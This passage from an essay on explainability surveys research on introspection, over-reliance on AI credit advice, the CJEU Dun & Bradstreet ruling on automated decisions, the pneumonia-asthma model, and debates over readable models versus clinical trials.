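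If Grassi and colleagues are right, the experiments are weaker evidence that people don't know their own minds, and the word "sincere" in the critics' first step doesn't apply in many cases. But the conclusion still holds, because a person who knows they are holding the wrong photograph and politely praises the nose in it has given the experimenter a false explanation that sounds true.

### When people do know

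Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report the causes of their choices and reactions accurately when the real cause is easy to notice and plausible, and when there are few other plausible causes. For example, someone who dislikes a stranger because the stranger hit them will get the reason right. They thought car mechanics would also correctly explain how they tell an ignition fault from a carburettor fault, because mechanics learn explicit rules for this.

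Later studies are more favourable to self-knowledge. Newell and Shanks cite several in which people predicted their own responses better than observers did. They also describe an experiment in which people learned to make predictions from several clues and, after each prediction, rated how much they had relied on each clue. These ratings agreed well with the weights that the researchers calculated from the predictions.

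In another study, 32 doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs, such as those that lower cholesterol, to 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at twelve bar charts, including their own. Each chart showed how strongly various facts about the patients had influenced one doctor's decisions. When asked to pick the three charts most like themselves, the doctors included their own 48 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Some of these doctors may have recognised a pattern that they couldn't have put into words.

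The most encouraging results come from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, by Morris, Carlson and colleagues. People chose between options that differed in several attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of participants also described their method of choosing completely correctly, two to three times as many as expected by chance. Decision scientists had expected people to know considerably less about their weights.

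So people seem fairly good at reporting how they weighed things they were deliberately comparing, and poor at reporting influences they had no reason to consider. We know this because the researchers in each study could compare what people said with a measure of the real influences.

### Reasons as commitments

The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki think that a stated reason is partly a commitment. On their view, the speaker lets others know what to expect, and then acts to live up to it. They think that treating a reason only as a report of something that happened inside the speaker, as the discussion has so far, overlooks much of what people do when they give reasons.

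This would explain how people understand one another so well while knowing so little about what goes on in anyone's head. We can predict that a driver will stop at a red light without knowing anything about their brain, because drivers keep to the rule and others object when they don't. McGeer calls this side of everyday psychology *regulative*. People learn what counts as a sensible reason and adjust their behaviour to fit the reasons they give. Zawidzki calls the wider process *mindshaping*, in contrast to mindreading. Teaching, imitation and correction make people easier for each other to predict.

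Suppose Priya runs a small team, and Sam asks her for a week off in March. She refuses, saying that two people are already away that week. In fact, she has just argued with her boss and would have refused anyone. In April Sam asks for a week when only one person is away. Priya would rather keep him in the office, but she can't refuse without contradicting the reason she gave him, so she agrees. In May Nadia, whom she likes, asks for a week when two people are away. Priya is about to say yes, but remembers Sam and says no. By summer the whole team checks the calendar before asking her, and they can nearly always predict her answer.

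The reason Priya gave in March correctly explains what she did in April and May *because* she gave it. This supports the constitution claim better than anything in the Quarto experiment, since here the exchange helped create the fact that makes the explanation true. Her team might not have learned as much about the summer from a scan of her brain in March as they did from her excuse.

A little evidence suggests that something similar happens with swapped choices. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that in some experiments people came to prefer the option the experimenter had secretly swapped in. They may have been living up to their stated reasons, although just believing they had chosen the option could have the same effect. Living up to a reason isn't always good. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993)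 suggest that thinking about why we like something can be disruptive, because the reasons that come to mind are the accessible and plausible ones. For example, someone who loves a Monet but can't say why may talk themselves into a different opinion.

The reply works for agents who can be held to their word. Priya remembers what she said, cares about being caught out, and controls who gets leave. Her team also remembers and can complain. These conditions are harder to meet for an agent such as a language model that starts each conversation afresh.

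The reply doesn't help anyone find the cause of a past choice. Priya's fairness in May can't make the calendar the reason she refused Sam in March. If Sam suspected another reason, he would have to find out how she had treated similar requests on calmer days, or what else had happened that afternoon. If he asked her again, she would probably still cite the calendar, and by then she might believe it.

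A commitment is also hard to keep when the speaker doesn't know what influences their choices. A shopper who has promised to judge stockings only by their quality may honestly try to do so and still choose the right-hand pair because of its position. To keep the promise, they would first have to learn that position matters, and then perhaps get someone to shuffle the pairs. Nisbett and Wilson learned this by counting which pairs people chose, since none of the shoppers could have told them.

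## Credit decisions: a conversational assistant and a court ruling

Counting choices also works when the explanations come from a computer. Researchers can give people AI advice that is sometimes wrong, explain it in different ways, and count how often people follow it. They call it *over-reliance* when people follow wrong advice even though their own judgement was right, and *under-reliance* when people ignore advice that was right.

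In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (XAI is short for explainable AI), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge whether each of ten loan applicants was creditworthy, based on eleven facts such as income, the size of the loan and whether the applicant had a credit history. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. The researchers chose ten cases of which the AI got seven right, because a pilot group without AI had been right about 60 per cent of the time and they wanted advice that was useful but risky to follow blindly.

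One group saw only the AI's verdict. A second group also had a dashboard, where they could switch between five kinds of explanation:

- A partial dependence plot shows how the model's predictions change in general when one fact, such as income, changes.
- SHAP estimates how strongly each fact about this applicant counted for or against the verdict.
- MACE finds the smallest change to the application that would reverse the verdict.
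- The What-If tool lets people edit the application and see the new verdict.
- A decision tree shows a sequence of tests that leads to the verdict.

Three more groups got the same five kinds of explanation from a conversational assistant. One group chose questions from buttons and menus, and the assistant followed a script. The second group's assistant was also scripted, but it brought up the three facts that the participant had called most important in their first decision and compared them with the AI's. This followed Miller's proposal that decision aids should give people evidence for and against their own ideas. The third group could type anything to an assistant running on OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which picked a suitable method of explanation and worded the result itself.

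### More agreement but no more accuracy

To find out whether people relied on the AI at the right times, He and his co-authors looked at the cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. They calculated two fractions:

rightly switching = times the person adopted the AI's correct answer ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

rightly keeping = times the person kept their own correct answer ÷ times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

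Suppose Marta gets seven of the ten applications right on her own. She disagrees with the AI about four, and each of them is right about two. If she switches to the AI's answer on all four, she gains two correct answers and loses two, so she still has seven. She scores 1 for rightly switching and 0 for rightly keeping. If she switched only on the two of those four that she had wrong, she would have nine.

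| Average for each group | Verdict only | Dashboard | Scripted assistant | Scripted, with own reasons | GPT-4 assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Rightly switching | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Rightly keeping | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy of final answers | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
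| Minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Every group given explanations agreed with the AI significantly more often than the group without them, and was significantly worse at keeping its own correct answers. The differences in accuracy were not significant. Anyone who always copied the AI would have been right 70 per cent of the time, more than any group's average.

There were only two possible answers, so we can work out from the averages how many of the AI's correct verdicts and mistakes people accepted. With the verdict alone, they accepted about 5.3 of its seven correct verdicts and 2.1 of its three mistakes. With the GPT-4 assistant, they accepted about 6.1 correct verdicts and 2.8 mistakes. The additional correct verdicts and mistakes almost cancel out, much as they did for Marta.

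The study is better evidence about explanations in general than about conversation. Most of the drop in rightly keeping one's own answer, from 0.57 to 0.29, came with the dashboard, which involved no conversation. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the dashboard group, but He and colleagues report no significant difference between the GPT-4 group and the scripted-assistant groups. They added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, outside their preregistered plan. Since the AI made only three mistakes, each participant had at most three chances to rightly keep an answer.

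Pay may also have contributed. Participants earned £4 for a task meant to take half an hour, plus 5p for each correct decision. Those with the GPT-4 assistant spent about an hour on it, and some may have accepted the AI's verdict just to finish. GPT-4 is also well behind the models of late 2026. A better model might explain the verdicts more clearly, but might also make the wrong ones more convincing.

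People who used the dashboard and people who used the two scripted assistants rated their understanding of the AI about equally, and the researchers rejected their hypothesis that conversation would improve it. Their abstract still says that conversation can give people a better understanding of the AI than a dashboard does, which these results do not support. The researchers reported partial support for a similar hypothesis about trust because people with the scripted assistants found the AI marginally more understandable and predictable than people with the dashboard did, but that difference was not significant.

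The researchers also measured understanding more objectively, by comparing the three facts each participant called most important with SHAP's ranking of what mattered to the model. The GPT-4 group had the worst match of the four groups with explanations, even though it had used SHAP more often than the groups with scripted assistants. The measure is flawed because participants were naming the facts that had influenced *their own* decisions, so someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would have scored badly. But the GPT-4 group hardly ever disagreed with the model, so this flaw can't explain much of its low score. Participants in that group seem to have adopted the model's answers without relying on the same facts.

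All of this could have happened even if the explanations were faithful. If the model turned someone down for having no credit history, SHAP could show this correctly and the refusal could still be a mistake. The Digitalis Advisor's explanation about thyroid disease had the same problem. The participants needed to know whether the applicant would repay the loan, but the explanations showed why the model made its prediction.

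### An illusion of understanding

He and colleagues suspect that the explanations gave people an *illusion of explanatory depth*, the belief that one understands how something works more deeply than one does. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced the term in 2002. The objects in their studies included a sewing machine, a crossbow and a mobile phone, according to Edge's *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known?* (2017).

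*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. For four of these, they wrote out a step-by-step causal explanation.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
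5. They rated their understanding again.

In different versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta). This makes sense, because people notice at once when they can't name a capital, but they may use a zip every day without ever having to say what the slider does to the teeth.

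*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a speaker wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. Another possible cause is that people feel they know whatever they can easily look up or ask an AI, as *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* points out. Both could easily happen with a chatbot that answers every question about a loan.

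Some direct evidence suggests that the illusion extends to AI. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) gave SHAP-based explanations to 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers, none of them technical users. The participants felt they understood the model less well once the researchers examined their understanding.

But nobody in the loan study had to explain how the AI reached its verdicts and then rate their understanding again, which is the step that reveals the illusion. The study's best evidence is a set of correlations. People who felt that the explanations had improved their understanding tended to be worse at keeping their own correct answers (−0.29), and so did people who found the explanations useful (−0.30). These correlations are modest, and they would also appear if trusting people both give high ratings and follow advice. The researchers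 found that a general tendency to trust automation correlated with both. They also excluded the GPT-4 group, where the illusion should have been strongest, from their test of self-rated understanding.

The idea that an illusion of understanding causes over-reliance is plausible but untested. One could test it by asking half the participants to write down, before their final decision, how the AI reached its verdict. If the idea is right, they should lose some confidence in their understanding and accept fewer of the AI's mistakes. If they lost confidence but accepted just as many mistakes, something else would have to be causing the over-reliance.

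### Other tests, and assistants that argue

Later results are mixed. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, cites work in which conversation improved people's reliance compared with static explanations, and other work in which it led them to over-rely on an AI that was wrong.

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained a model on too little data, so that it made visible mistakes when predicting bicycle rentals from the weather, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. All 42 participants could see graphs of how each factor affected the predictions. About half could also talk to an assistant based on a language model, and the others had a fixed page of questions and answers. In a practice round, participants saw how far off the model and their own guesses had been. They then made predictions without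 help and answered questions about the model.

People in both groups predicted more accurately than the model, with an average error of 99 bicycles compared with the model's 121. The group with the assistant correctly answered 50 per cent of the questions about how the model worked, and the other group 47 per cent. On questions about where the model went wrong, the scores were 34 and 31 per cent, and neither difference between the groups was significant.

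Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a much larger sample to change this. That seems too confident, because a rough calculation from their figures suggests the assistant's true effect on understanding could be anything from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 15. The study shows that people with explanations don't necessarily defer to a faulty model. These participants knew in advance that the model was imperfect, and they saw it fail. That may have mattered more than the type of help they had, though the study had no group without feedback to test this.

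Some users are also wary of chatbots. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), people found a chatbot useful and efficient, but their preference shifted towards a dashboard when they were asked which they could use with confidence. They felt the dashboard was based more directly on data they could inspect.

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compares a chatbot with a dashboard for explaining a model that predicts heart disease. The five participants saw advantages in both, so the comparison is weak evidence about which is better. But the chatbot's design would suit a lender. Its language model chooses which explanation method to run but never receives the result. The program shows the result to the user in a fixed template, so the language model can't reword or embellish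 it. The drawback is that the language model can't discuss the result either.

The strongest evidence for conversation comes from an assistant built to disagree with people. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked 153 people to predict whether applicants would get into graduate school. Some worked alone, and some saw the AI's prediction with a standard explanation. The rest first said how much each fact about the applicant, such as grades, counted for or against admission. They then saw the AI's opinion on each fact and could argue where they disagreed.

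The AI was right only half the time, because the researchers had chosen hard cases. With the standard explanation, people ended up with the AI's answer in 65 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. With the deliberating assistant, this fell to 47 per cent, and accuracy rose from 52 to 60 per cent. (These figures include cases where the person had agreed with the AI from the start, so they are not directly comparable with those from the loan study.)

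People who used the deliberating assistant do seem to have become better at telling good advice from bad. Because the AI was no better than a coin toss, general suspicion would also have reduced over-reliance, but it would have made people reject much more of the good advice too. They rejected 32 per cent of it with the deliberating assistant and 29 per cent with the standard explanation, which is not a significant difference. Each person judged only four applicants, though, and they were not significantly more accurate than people who had worked alone. The study also can't separate the effect of arguing with the AI from the effect of having to spell out one's own reasons first.

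The assistant could also change its mind. It revised its opinion on each point with this formula:

new AI opinion = [(1 − U) × AI's opinion + S × person's opinion] ÷ (1 − U + S)

U is the AI's uncertainty, from 0 to 1, and S scores the strength of the person's argument. Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades add 20 percentage points to their chance of admission, and the person estimates 5. If U is 0.4 and S is 0.3, the AI's new estimate is (0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 5) ÷ 0.9 = 15 points.

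This is literally co-construction, since the result is a weighted average of the two parties' estimates. It may well be a better estimate of the applicant's chances. But it no longer describes the prediction model, which still adds 20 points for those grades, so anyone who wants to know why the model made its original prediction needs the old number. The interface sensibly keeps the AI's original overall prediction on screen beside the revised one.

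Making people question advice doesn't always help. In the loan study, the scripted assistant that brought up people's own reasons had much the same purpose as the deliberating one, but it did no better than the plain script. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes another design in which, when people trust the AI most, they get reasons why it might be wrong. It cites earlier studies in which such counter-explanations reduced over-reliance.

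Measuring accuracy alone can miss how an assistant affects people's reasoning. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared assistants that recommend an answer with assistants that help people examine their own hypotheses. The 290 participants performed equally well with both, but those who got recommendations settled for less evidence and made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible as novices. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that measures of reliance also don't distinguish between people who accept a correct answer after checking the evidence and people who accept it because the interface encourages them to defer.

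### The refused phone contract

The participants in the loan study played the lender. Applicants need explanations for a different reason, to decide whether to challenge a credit decision.

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court documents call CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that rates people's credit, had used an automated assessment and found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The firm went to court and argued that, because of its trade secrets, it didn't have to say more than it already had.

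The information the firm had given CK was not much help. It had sent her a score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the firm had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce this decision. The city declined because it considered that the firm had done enough, although the firm had told her nothing more since the decision.

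CK took the city to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert. The expert concluded that the firm had to give her the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which it treated different data alike. The expert also thought the firm should list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

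The GDPR entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court what this means, and in particular whether CK had to receive enough information to check whether the decision was based on what the firm told her. The Vienna court feared that the right would otherwise be useless, because any company could supply false information.

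### Why a formula is not enough

In February 2025, the Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation had to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

A company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. A complex process doesn't excuse the company from explaining. The judges based this on the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

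The words "actually applied" add a second requirement. The Vienna court had seen clear signs that the firm's account was untrue, since a very good score doesn't fit with a refusal. The Court of Justice replied that if the real assessment differed from the one the firm had described to CK, the firm had to explain how it had reached the real result.

Suppose a firm could answer someone like CK with one of three letters. The first contains a page of correct equations. The second says that the firm gave her age, address and payment record equal weight, which is easy to follow but false. The third says that her address lowered her score more than anything else and that she would have got the contract if she still lived at her old one. The firm has checked this by rerunning the procedure that rejected her, using the old address. Only the third letter seems to meet both requirements, because it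 is intelligible and, as far as it goes, faithful.

The judges themselves suggested something like the third letter, saying that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. MACE and the What-If tool produce this kind of information, which a firm can get by changing the inputs and watching the output, without looking at the formula. This gives some support to the substitution claim. But whoever runs the test has to use the procedure that actually rejected CK. The same test on the "equal weighting" version would produce a letter that was just as clear but wrong about her case.

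The ruling turns the communication claim into a legal duty, though judges interpreting a law don't settle what an explanation is. It doesn't support the constitution claim, because the firm must give CK an account she *can* understand, and a good letter could do that without any exchange. She is entitled to dispute the decision afterwards, but no discussion with the firm could change which procedure it had used.

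A lender with a very complex model may struggle to meet both requirements at once, which is one argument for using models simple enough to read.

### Who gets to check

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data where this would reveal a company's trade secrets. The Court of Justice ruled that a country can't decide this in advance with a general rule. A company that wants to protect a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. It can't simply refuse the person all information.

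CK may therefore receive an explanation whose accuracy only an official or a judge can check. The Vienna court had suggested that she must be able to verify it herself, but the judges did not say this. This is a reasonable compromise if officials do check the explanation, and if they or their experts can understand what they are shown.

It also means that people will often have to take the explanation on trust. CK had reason to doubt hers because the firm had sent her a very good score after a refusal. If it had sent a poor score with the same account of equal weighting, the letter would have made sense to her, and she would probably have had no reason to ask anyone to check it.

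## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

Like CK, researchers on a large medical project in the mid-1990s became suspicious when they found that one of their own models contained a rule no physician would accept.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes models that estimated how likely a patient with pneumonia was to die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is safer for them and cheaper. The most accurate models were neural networks. A less accurate program learned if-then rules that people could read, including one that patients with asthma are less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

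The rule was true of the hospital records. Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care, their risk is much higher than average. A hospital that relied on the rule could have sent home some of the patients who most needed to be admitted.

Nobody found the rule in the neural network, but the researchers reasoned that a network trained on the same records must have learned it too. They knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

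The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, a simple method that gives each fact about the patient a weight and adds up the results. Its weight for asthma also lowered the predicted risk, but the researchers could see that weight and change it.

### Why held-out records would have rewarded the mistake

Researchers usually test a model on *held-out* records, which are records not used to train it. The pneumonia researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one set of records, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77. On another set of 14,199 patients, about 11 per cent of whom died, the network scored only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression.

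A good score on this test could not have ruled out the asthma problem, because hospitals had treated the held-out patients in the same way as the rest. Imagine that the held-out records include 100 people with asthma, of whom 5 died after intensive care and 20 would have died at home. A model that puts their risk at 5 per cent matches the records. A model that puts it at 20 per cent, which is what the hospital needs to know, looks badly wrong. The two figures answer different questions:

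what the records show = P(death, given the patient's condition and the usual treatment)

what the hospital needs = P(death, given the patient's condition and treatment at home)

The better a model learns patients' risk of death with the treatment they received, the more it will underestimate their risk without that treatment for any group that physicians treat with special care. More records of the same kind wouldn't help. In a talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on a million patients that scores 0.95 on held-out records, and said it still wouldn't be safe to use until an expert could understand and edit it.

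### A model that physicians could edit

Caruana and his co-authors returned to the second set of records with a newer kind of readable model. It has a graph for each fact about the patient, showing how many points each value adds to the risk or takes away. A few extra terms cover pairs of facts, such as age and cancer. The points simply add up:

risk score = baseline + points for age + points for asthma + … + points for pairs

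probability of death = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−risk score))

A score of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10 per cent. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises an otherwise average patient's risk to about 23 per cent or more.

| Method | AUC | Readable? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | Yes |
| Random forests (many decision trees combined) | 0.846 | No |
| LogitBoost (many small models added in sequence) | 0.849 | No |
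| Graphs for single facts | 0.854 | Yes |
| Graphs for single facts and ten pairs | 0.858 | Yes |

*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the readable model was as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s, but it makes this comparison on the records where the networks had only a small lead. It gives no result for the readable model on the records where the gap was 0.09.

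The new model had learned the asthma pattern too, but a physician could delete or redraw that graph. The model also rated people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as safer than average, probably for the same reason. Researchers in the earlier study had not recognised these two patterns, although they also had readable models, which shows that people can overlook a mistake even in a model they can read.

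Reading the model also didn't explain why asthma patients survived. The graph showed that the model subtracted points for asthma, but only someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma could explain why. The justification for MYCIN's tetracycline rule was likewise medical knowledge that the program didn't contain. It is also hard to tell from the records how high to redraw the graph, because they presumably include few asthma patients whom physicians treated at home.

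Someone could probably have found the rule in the neural network just by questioning it. They could have entered two imaginary patients who differed only in whether they had asthma and compared the predictions. This case supports the substitution claim fairly well. There were only 46 facts about each patient, so researchers could have tried them one at a time, although there are also 1,035 pairs and far more combinations of three. With the readable model, physicians can go through a list of what it does without having to guess what to ask. This advantage shrinks as models grow. Caruana and his co-authors built another model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. They looked at the top six terms for each of three patients rather than trying to examine the whole model.

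### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that hospitals and courts should use readable models instead of black boxes wherever they can. A *black box* is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that a company keeps secret. A common way to explain one is to train a second, simpler model to imitate it. Rudin objects that the imitation can't match the original everywhere, because if it did, we wouldn't need the original. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and nobody knows in advance which cases those are.

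Even an imitation that always gives the same answers may give them for different reasons. Courts in the United States use a commercial tool called COMPAS to predict whether people will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. If she is right, ProPublica's model was not a faithful explanation, however well it predicted the scores. (This wouldn't show that COMPAS is fair, which is a separate question.)

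COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If people make typing errors in 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules that a computer learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for the following people:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
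- anyone with more than three earlier offences

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else and was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant could check the result in a few seconds, and a judge could see that the list ignores how serious the current charge is. COMPAS ignores this too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know.

She therefore suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

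An explanation can leave out a great deal and still be true, so Rudin goes too far when she says that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". She is right only about a model built to imitate another in every case. CK could read in a letter that she would have got the phone contract at her old address, and this could be true even if the letter left out everything else about the formula. Rudin's argument about accuracy is stronger, at least for data such as ages, convictions and laboratory results. She had worked on many applications in medicine and justice and found none that needed a complete black box. For images, she claims only that *some* forms of readability needn't reduce accuracy.

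However, making a model readable doesn't correct the records behind it. The three rules predict arrests, which depend on the police as well as on people's behaviour, much as the pneumonia deaths depended on treatment. If police arrest some groups more readily for the same behaviour, the list will rate those groups as riskier. A reader is more likely to notice this with the list than with COMPAS, but still has to know something about policing.

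### Explanations that reassure

Two papers from 2021 share Rudin's distrust of explanations added afterwards but recommend something else. Babic, Gerke and colleagues say in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that such explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the black box better. They add that changing a few pixels in a scan can produce a very different explanation, and that even experts may be unable to say why. When something goes wrong, an explanation that only approximates the model can also mislead investigators.

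Babic and his co-authors would still use a black box to detect irregular heart rhythms if it were more accurate than a readable model. They want regulators to rely more on clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, and less on whether anyone can explain the system. But for decisions such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, they would give up some accuracy for a readable model, so that everyone can know the procedure in advance.

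They also suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the prediction changes, and cite growing evidence that this makes people more willing to accept an algorithm's predictions. Greater acceptance isn't clearly an advantage, given the over-reliance in the loan study. Changing the inputs would be more useful for checking for mistakes like the asthma rule.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, are also sceptical about explaining decisions for individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation instead, and caution against requiring explanations for models in clinical use. External validation usually means testing a model on records from other hospitals. This would catch a model that had learned the quirks of one hospital, but not the asthma rule if the other hospitals also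 sent asthma patients to intensive care.

Researchers had not settled the matter by 2026. They still wanted explanations, but the objections from 2018 and 2021 still seem to apply. A 2025 article, *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship*, calls all the approaches so far "somewhat unsatisfactory", but argues that physicians should be able to reconstruct which factors mattered. *The crucial role of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, from the same year, argues that good performance measures alone can't ensure that a system is fair and reliable. A 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, found that added explanations were unstable, had limited fidelity and had not been tested enough in clinics. Another review that year, *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, nevertheless presents explainability as a central solution to the black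 box problem.

### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London thinks the critics hold AI to a stricter standard than physicians apply to their own treatments. He traces our expectation that experts explain their advice back to ancient Greece. It suits structural engineers, who know enough about loads and materials to say why a bridge will stand. Physicians often know much less about why their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.

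Physicians' judgement can be just as opaque. When they adapt a treatment to a patient who is older or sicker than the trial participants, they often can't say exactly what they are basing the decision on, and equally qualified colleagues may decide differently.

London also argues that relying on plausible mechanisms has done harm. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible because they believed this would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and more of them got cancer and died than in the comparison group. About half of the drugs that reach the last phase of trials fail, although researchers presumably had a reason to expect each one to work.

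London would judge a medical AI system much as regulators judge a drug. Its makers should state exactly what it is for, test it against current care in trials that measure what matters to patients, and keep checking it after hospitals start to use it. If a black box is more accurate than a readable model, choosing the readable one means some patients will go undiagnosed or have tests they didn't need. London thinks a general preference for readable models can therefore lead to deaths.

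The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, is very good evidence for his side. Some people have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and physicians hoped that suppressing these would prevent sudden deaths. The drugs encainide and flecainide did suppress them. In CAST, 755 patients took one of these drugs and 743 took a placebo. The researchers stopped this comparison after an average of ten months because more patients were dying on the drugs. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that these patients were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on the placebo, and 3.6 times as likely to die from a disturbance of the heartbeat. The estimates are quite uncertain, and the first could be anything from 1.6 to 4.5, but even the lowest value in that range would mean the drugs did harm.

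Part of the mechanism was right. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs suppressed the extra beats even as deaths increased. The mistake was to assume that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths, and no explanation of how the drugs suppressed them could have shown that assumption to be false.

Trials have limits too. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes physicians for applying the result to people with quite different heart conditions, whom CAST had not studied. Knowing why the drug killed people helps in judging how far the result carries over to other patients.

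### Would a trial have caught the asthma rule?

London argues that the pneumonia model is right about asthma patients if its purpose is to predict who will die under standard care. Hospitals could then use it to find people who need more than standard care. Using it to decide whom to send home would be a mistake, because nobody had validated it for that task. He adds that every patient's outcome reflects the treatment they received, so correcting the asthma graph leaves the same problem in the rest of the model. Making a model readable may even encourage people to mistake its associations for causes.

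This is a fair criticism of the repair. But the asthma rule alerted the researchers to the problem, and without it they might well have thought the model suited their purpose. London suggests that better treatment records would have let even a simple system learn how dangerous pneumonia is for asthma patients outside intensive care. That would work only if enough asthma patients had been treated elsewhere, and physicians may have sent only the mildest cases there.

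The remaining option is a trial in which physicians follow the model's predictions when deciding whom to admit for half the patients and use their own judgement for the other half. Suppose that 5 per cent of patients have asthma, that 5 per cent of these die if treated in intensive care and 20 per cent if sent home, and that both methods work equally well for everyone else. If 11 per cent of patients die when physicians use their own judgement, about 11.75 per cent will die when they follow the model. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, the researchers would need about 28,000 patients in each half. Physicians following the model would send home 1,400 people with asthma, and about 210 of them would die because of it.

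The trial could be much smaller if the researchers planned to compare asthma patients separately. About 1,500 patients in each half would be enough, and about 11 people would die because of the rule. CAST, which was about half the size of this trial, began in 1987, and its researchers stopped testing the two drugs in 1989, so this trial might also take a couple of years. But the researchers would have to suspect asthma in advance. If they looked only at total deaths, and the model made better decisions than physicians about other patients, they might conclude that the model was a success. In practice, a committee reviewing each death might notice the pattern sooner, or a physician might refuse to send an asthma patient home.

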